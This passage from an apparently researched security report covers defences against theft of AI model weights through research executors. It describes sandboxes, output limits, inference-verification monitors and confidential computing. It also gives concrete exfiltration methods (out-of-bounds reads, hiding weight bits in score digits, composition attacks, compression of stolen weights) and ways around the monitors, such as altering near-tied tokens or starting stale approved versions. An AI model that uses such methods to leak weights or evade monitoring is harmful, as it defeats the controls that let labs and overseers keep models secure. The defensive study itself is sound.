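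AI tools have already helped people find flaws in these frameworks, as TransFuzz did in PyTorch, but GPU code may be harder for a model to search. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer to confirm each suspected memory error, and had seen no false alarms. AddressSanitizer doesn't cover GPU memory, and Nvidia's memcheck, which does, missed most of the deliberate errors in Singh and colleagues' tests. Without a reliable checker, a model has more trouble telling a real flaw from a mistaken guess, which slows down defenders as well as attackers.

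### The defender's advantages

A laboratory can use the same models to look for flaws in its own executor before an attacker does. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, but warn of a difficult transition. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start fixing their software. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

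Finding flaws is faster than fixing them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. A laboratory can protect its own executor sooner because it can change its copy without waiting for the maintainers, or remove an operation until someone fixes it. It should install a fix before sending it to a public project, since the published change would show an attacker where to look.

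Chrome's developers are already fixing flaws on a very large scale. Chrome 149 fixed a record 429, and Google links the pace of discovery to AI tools, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026). *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reports another 230 fixes in a single September update. Yet four days after releasing Chrome 149, Google had to fix a zero-day in V8 that the release hadn't fixed. The number of exploited zero-days hasn't fallen either, though eight a year is too few to show a modest improvement.

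The executor's owner can also decide who submits graphs, which a browser can't do. If only 200 named researchers have access, an attacker has to take over one of their machines or accounts before trying an exploit. The laboratory can keep a copy of every graph, so a failed attack leaves evidence engineers can examine. That makes unreliable exploits risky to use, but the risk will deter attackers less if models keep making exploits more reliable. Restricting access also helps less when AI systems write the experiments, because a compromised system already has permission to submit graphs, perhaps thousands a day.

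Charrier and colleagues' review doesn't mention an attack on any of the four executors, or a state stealing model weights through one. This is weak reassurance, because the review covers only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, and a laboratory that lost its weights this way might never notice or might keep quiet. The review does describe a 2025 campaign, linked by Google to China, in which spies targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code that could help them find new zero-days. A laboratory that writes its own hardened executor should expect spies to want that source code too.

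## Protecting weights when the executor fails

Developers usually recommend a sandbox for untrusted models, but an executor's sandbox has to contain the weights as well as the attacker's graph.

### A sandbox with the weights inside

Suppose a laboratory has confined its executor so that, once the process has loaded the weights, it can't open files, use the network or start other programs. Graphs arrive through one channel and results leave through another. The executor accepts only arithmetic, but one lookup kernel rejects positions that are too high and mistakenly accepts negative ones, as ONNX Runtime's ArrayFeatureExtractor once did.

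An attacker sends a graph that looks up positions −250,000 to −1 in a small tensor. Each element takes four bytes, so the kernel reads the megabyte of memory just before the tensor, which in this case holds part of a weight table. The kernel copies that megabyte into an ordinary result, and the executor sends it out through the permitted channel. Nothing crashes, and the process makes only system calls that a legitimate graph could also cause, so the sandbox works as designed but doesn't stop the leak.

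An attacker who exploited a flaw to take full control of the executor process could fill every result with weights. The sandbox would still block access to other machines and force all the stolen data through the result channel. At the other end of that channel, a separate program with no access to the weights can count the bytes, check their format and enforce a quota for each researcher. This output gate might need only a few hundred lines of code, and it would keep working even if the attacker took over the executor.

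### Leaks that need no bug

A flawless executor can also leak weights, because every useful result depends on them. Even if a laboratory returns only test scores, an attacker could write a graph that calculates a correct score of 0.81, puts part of a weight in the next two digits and returns 0.8137. Ordinary scores have digits there too, so the number looks normal.

A result of b bits can reveal at most b bits about the weights, however the graph is designed. For example, a score between 0 and 1 rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits (log₂ 101). A thousand such scores a day could leak at most about 830 bytes, so leaking the weights of a large model would take millions of years.

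A 256-bit encryption key is much smaller than the weights and would fit into 39 of those scores. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and keep them until they find a way to decrypt them. Such an attacker needs only the key to obtain the model. A separate component should therefore decrypt the weights, so that the key never enters the executor's memory.

The count of leaked bits has to include everything the attacker can observe. If an attacker can distinguish 1,000 running times, each graph leaks up to 10 more bits, which is more than the score carries. The output gate can reduce this leak by releasing results at fixed times and giving the same error message for every failure.

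### How long two terabytes take to leave

Researchers usually want more than a rounded score, so the output limit has to be higher. The time a thief needs is

T = M / (c × R),

where M is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the thief compresses them, and R is the amount of data that can leave per day. For the trillion-weight model used as an example earlier, M is two terabytes.

Thieves can compress weights much more than a laboratory would for its own use, because they can repair the damage afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a table of typical patterns. They then retrained the recovered model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. A model with 1.5 billion weights shrank to 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge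 test fell by only 1.6%.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold when starting from 16 bits per weight. Their upper figure of 100-fold is less certain because it is based mainly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, and less on tests of recovered models.

| Outgoing data | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed 16-fold (125 GB) | Compressed 100-fold (20 GB) |
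|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 33 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 GB per day | 2 days | 3 hours | 29 minutes |
| 10 GB per day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 1 GB per day | 5.5 years | 125 days | 20 days |
| 100 MB per day | 55 years | 3.4 years | 200 days |
| 10 MB per day | 548 years | 34 years | 5.5 years |

With a limit of 1 GB per day, an attacker could extract the smallest version of the model in under three weeks, though the full model would take much longer. For extraction to take at least a year even with 100-fold compression, the laboratory would have to keep the limit below about 55 MB per day.

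These times assume that the thief gets the whole allowance. If 200 researchers share 1 GB per day equally, each gets 5 MB per day, and a thief with one account would need 11 years to take even the smallest version. A thief who controlled the executor could also hide weights in other people's results, but would have to collect them from those people's machines.

### Repeating the calculation elsewhere

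A laboratory can also check whether the executor produced the results it should have. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for servers that answer users' questions. A trusted server repeats the calculation with the same random seed and looks for tokens that differ. Small rounding differences cause some innocent mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them. For a model with 30 billion weights, the paper estimates that the check limits a thief to less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. At 1,000 GB of traffic per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

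Patient attackers can leak more slowly. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combined weak evidence from many responses. Their monitor needed a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, to catch attackers who didn't know the random seed. Attackers who knew the seed could change a token only where two choices were almost tied, which is also where innocent errors change tokens. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 responses. At that rate, a thief would need more than five trillion tokens to take 20 GB, so the method slows the theft of a large model, but a key is short enough to leak quickly.

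A laboratory could protect a research executor in the same way, by running each graph on two different systems, such as XLA and ONNX Runtime, and releasing the result only if they agree to within rounding error. The stray read at negative positions would probably fail this test, because the two systems arrange memory differently. But a graph that hides a weight in the digits of a score would pass, because both systems would correctly calculate the same score. Rinberg and colleagues exclude leaks of this kind, in which the weights come out through intended behaviour. The check also doubles the computation and puts the weights in a second executor, which needs the same confinement.

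### The SL5 standard's limit

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights are unusually large for secrets, so a limit on uploads might protect them even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that such limits are already part of ASL-3, a security level in Anthropic's safety policy.

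The SL5 Standard's *Prevent Exfiltration* requires hardware to limit the data leaving a Weight Enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media. The rule depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need, and the standard calls for other controls where they aren't. The standard doesn't specify the limit, which its *Open Questions* lists as unsettled.

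The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* also warns of composition attacks, which leak data by combining operations that are each authorised. For example, a graph could compare each weight with zero, multiply the results by powers of two and add them in groups of 32. Each resulting integer would hold the signs of 32 weights. Researchers need comparison, multiplication and addition for ordinary work, so any list of permitted operations would include them, and someone who reviewed the operations one at a time would find nothing wrong.

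### Reducing what has to be trusted

A tight output limit slows the theft of weights, but a laboratory still wants fewer ways for a graph to take over the executor. The designs below remove different parts of the trusted code base, and several can be combined.

| Design | What it removes from the trusted code | Cost to researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling on a machine without weights | The compiler, but only if something checks its output | A wait before each new graph | Exists |
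| Checking compiled kernels | The compiler and most of the GPU driver | Extra bounds checks in some kernels | Prototype |
| Signing compiled kernels | The storage and network between compiler and executor | No compilation on demand | Experimental tool |
| Fused kernels verified not to leak | Free combination of operations | Only calculations that someone has verified | Proposal |
| Small executor in a memory-safe language | Most of the C++ outside the kernels | Fewer operations and probably lower speed | Parts exist |
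| Fresh process for each job | No code, but leftovers from earlier jobs | Time to reload or reconnect the weights | Exists |
| Accelerator that excludes the host | The host's operating system, driver and framework | Programs fixed before they run | Prototypes |

### Checking and signing compiled kernels

A compiler on a separate machine can still produce hostile code, so the machine with the weights needs a way to check that code. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a checker for an AMD graphics card. It reads the finished machine code of each GPU kernel and works out a formula for every address the kernel can use. In one example, each thread writes four bytes at

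address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread).

With 128 blocks of 256 threads, numbered from zero, the part in brackets is at most 256 × 127 + 255 = 32,767. The kernel therefore writes only to the 131,072 bytes starting at the base address. The checker accepts the kernel if the program may write to all of that memory. When the kernel starts, a monitor confirms that the base address and thread counts match what the checker assumed. Since the checker reads machine code, it also covers errors that the compiler introduced.

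This doesn't work for a lookup such as a[b[i]], because b[i] could be any number. The programmer has to add a bounds check to the kernel before the checker will accept it. An executor's INDEX kernel would need one too.

Honeycomb has about 32,000 lines of Rust and removes the need to trust the AMD compiler and driver, which have about two million lines each. Mai and colleagues report a trusted code base 18 times smaller than a Linux-based system's, and a slowdown of about 2% on two small language models. Honeycomb isolates programs from each other, but lets each one use all of its own private memory. An executor would need a stricter rule that lets each kernel access only the tensors named in its step of the graph.

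Signing protects a kernel from tampering after someone has approved it. Triton normally reloads saved kernels without checking whether anyone has altered them. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes an experimental tool that checks a kernel's signature before loading it. When its developers overwrote part of a signed kernel with random bytes, the program stopped with an error.

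The tool can't sign a kernel while Triton is compiling it, so engineers have to run the program on a small scale, test the resulting kernels, copy them elsewhere and sign them. This suits a finished product better than research. In Red Hat's example configuration, Triton compiles any kernel that is missing from the signed collection, so a laboratory would have to turn that option off. PyTorch and vLLM have their own caches, which bypass the check after the first use.

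### Kernels verified not to leak

The SL5 standard's overview suggests running only fused kernels verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. A fused kernel combines several operations into one. If one kernel took a text and returned only the next token, an attacker couldn't stop after the first multiplication and read out the intermediate values. The laboratory could adopt this restriction without waiting for a chip maker to change its hardware.

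Proving that a kernel doesn't leak weights is still only a proposal, and "not leaking" is hard to define. A kernel whose output didn't depend on the weights would be useless, but even ordinary outputs can reveal weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a language model using only ordinary requests. A realistic proof would have to show that each kernel leaks at most a certain number of bits per run, and that kernels used together stay within an overall limit. The simplest such proof counts the output bits, which the output gate already does.

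Fusion also hides the internal values that many researchers want to study. The standard lists as an open question whether fused kernels are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally).

### Safer code and fresh processes

Engineers could write the parser, shape inference, memory planner and scheduler in Rust, as rustnn's developers have partly done for browser graphs. The GPU kernels are harder to replace. *ShadowScope* (2025) cites seven studies of memory-safety problems in them. A laboratory could write its own kernels for a hundred operations, with a bounds check on every lookup, but these kernels would probably be slower than Nvidia's.

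If each job runs in a fresh process, an attacker who takes over the executor loses control when the job ends and has to repeat the exploit with the next graph. If the executor also clears its memory between jobs, a graph can't read what an earlier one left behind.

Loading the weights afresh for every job is slow. Two terabytes of weights take 40 seconds to load at 50 GB per second, so loading them for a thousand jobs a day would take 11 hours. A separate process could keep the weights in GPU memory and share them with each new job, but a hostile graph could still read them. The laboratory could reduce the damage by sharing only the layers that a graph uses. A graph that uses one layer out of a hundred would then expose about 1% of the model.

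### Accelerators that exclude the host

In an ordinary server, the CPU's software controls the accelerator, so anyone who takes over the CPU can usually read the weights on it. Two prototypes remove the CPU from the trusted code base. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, changed the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A processor so that it works in this order:

1. The host copies encrypted weights and data to the processor.
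2. The processor blocks the host's access to that memory.
3. It checks the programs it has received and their order.
4. It decrypts the weights and data, and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the result before letting the host read it.

The third step guards against a hostile host adding a command that copies some weights into the result, which would be much like a composition attack. The model's owner calculates a cryptographic code from the approved sequence of programs, and the processor refuses to run the model if its own calculation doesn't match. This protection slowed a language model with 8 billion weights by 0.028% and a much smaller one by 0.91%.

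*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, an experimental extension to a Graphcore chip. The model's developer compiles the whole job in advance on a trusted, isolated machine. The compiled program fixes every data transfer, including those from the chip to the host, so a reviewer could list all the data that will leave the chip. Each job runs in a new isolated environment, and the chip clears its memory before and after the job. The slowdown was under 5%.

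Vaswani and colleagues say ITX needs significant work before production use. The SL5 Standard requires Weight Enclaves to encrypt the links between chips, which the prototype didn't do. ITX also still relies on the compiler to translate the job correctly. Dhar and colleagues criticise ITX for ruling out interactive work, in which researchers run one operation, look at the result and choose the next.

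Both designs assume that the host is hostile and that the model's owner approves the program. But a research executor may run a program written by a hostile researcher. If the laboratory automatically approves every valid graph, Ascend-CC will verify that the attacker's graph runs in the order the attacker chose. These accelerators would still help, because a graph that took over the host's software couldn't read the decrypted weights. However, the kernels run on the accelerator alongside the weights, so a flaw in a kernel could expose them.

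Nvidia's current Blackwell chips don't fully exclude the host. According to the SL5 standard, they rely on a protected area of the CPU to isolate memory and check code. The standard advises laboratories to approach chip makers early, because new security hardware takes years to develop.

### What confidential computing proves

Ascend-CC and ITX are forms of confidential computing. In a typical system, the signed proof of which code is running contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the program. A separate key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the hash matches an approved one, so a thief who swaps in a different program doesn't get the key.

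The fingerprint doesn't cover the graph, however, because the hardware calculates it when the executor starts and the graph arrives later as data. If a hostile graph then takes over the executor, the executor can still have a valid proof from before the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that parsing bugs, or flaws in libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, can expose memory inside the protected area.

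If the laboratory fixes a flaw in the executor but forgets to withdraw approval of the old version, an attacker who controls the machine can start that version, which the hardware will correctly report as approved, and get the key. Confidential computing also disables debugging and tracing inside the protected area, which makes it harder for the laboratory to watch its own executor for signs of attack.

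In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers the technology a significant extra layer of defence, despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications. For an executor, that layer mainly protects against administrators and other programs on the machine. RAND's conditions for the highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, also require someone to audit the code in advance and confirm that it doesn't leak the weights. That audit is the difficult requirement for the four existing systems to meet.

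### The cost to research

Researchers can reasonably object that these restrictions would prevent much of the work the executor is for. Recording 16,384 internal values for each of a million tokens, at four bytes per value, produces about 65 GB of data. With a limit of 1 GB per day for the whole laboratory, exporting it would take more than two months, even if nobody else used the executor. Delays for verification and signing could also let a competitor with looser rules get ahead.

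The SL5 standard's solution is to process the data inside the enclave and take out only what people need. If the researcher wants those values to train a simple classifier, the executor can train it inside the enclave and return 16,384 numbers, about 65 kB. This works well when researchers know in advance what to calculate, but less well for exploratory work, where they look through raw data for something unexpected. The executor must also support training, which adds to the trusted code.

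Laboratories can also do more of their work on lower-risk models. The SL5 Standard's *Isolation of System Components* keeps these models outside the enclaves, where researchers could develop and debug an experiment in ordinary PyTorch. They would then send only the finished version to the protected model. But some behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and safety researchers have particular reason to study it.

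The SL5 Standard aims for laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't expect them to accept all of this immediately. Meeting that timeline takes early work on software as well as hardware. A laboratory could start by recording which operations its researchers use and how much data they take out, then test a restricted executor on a less sensitive model while the old tools are still available.
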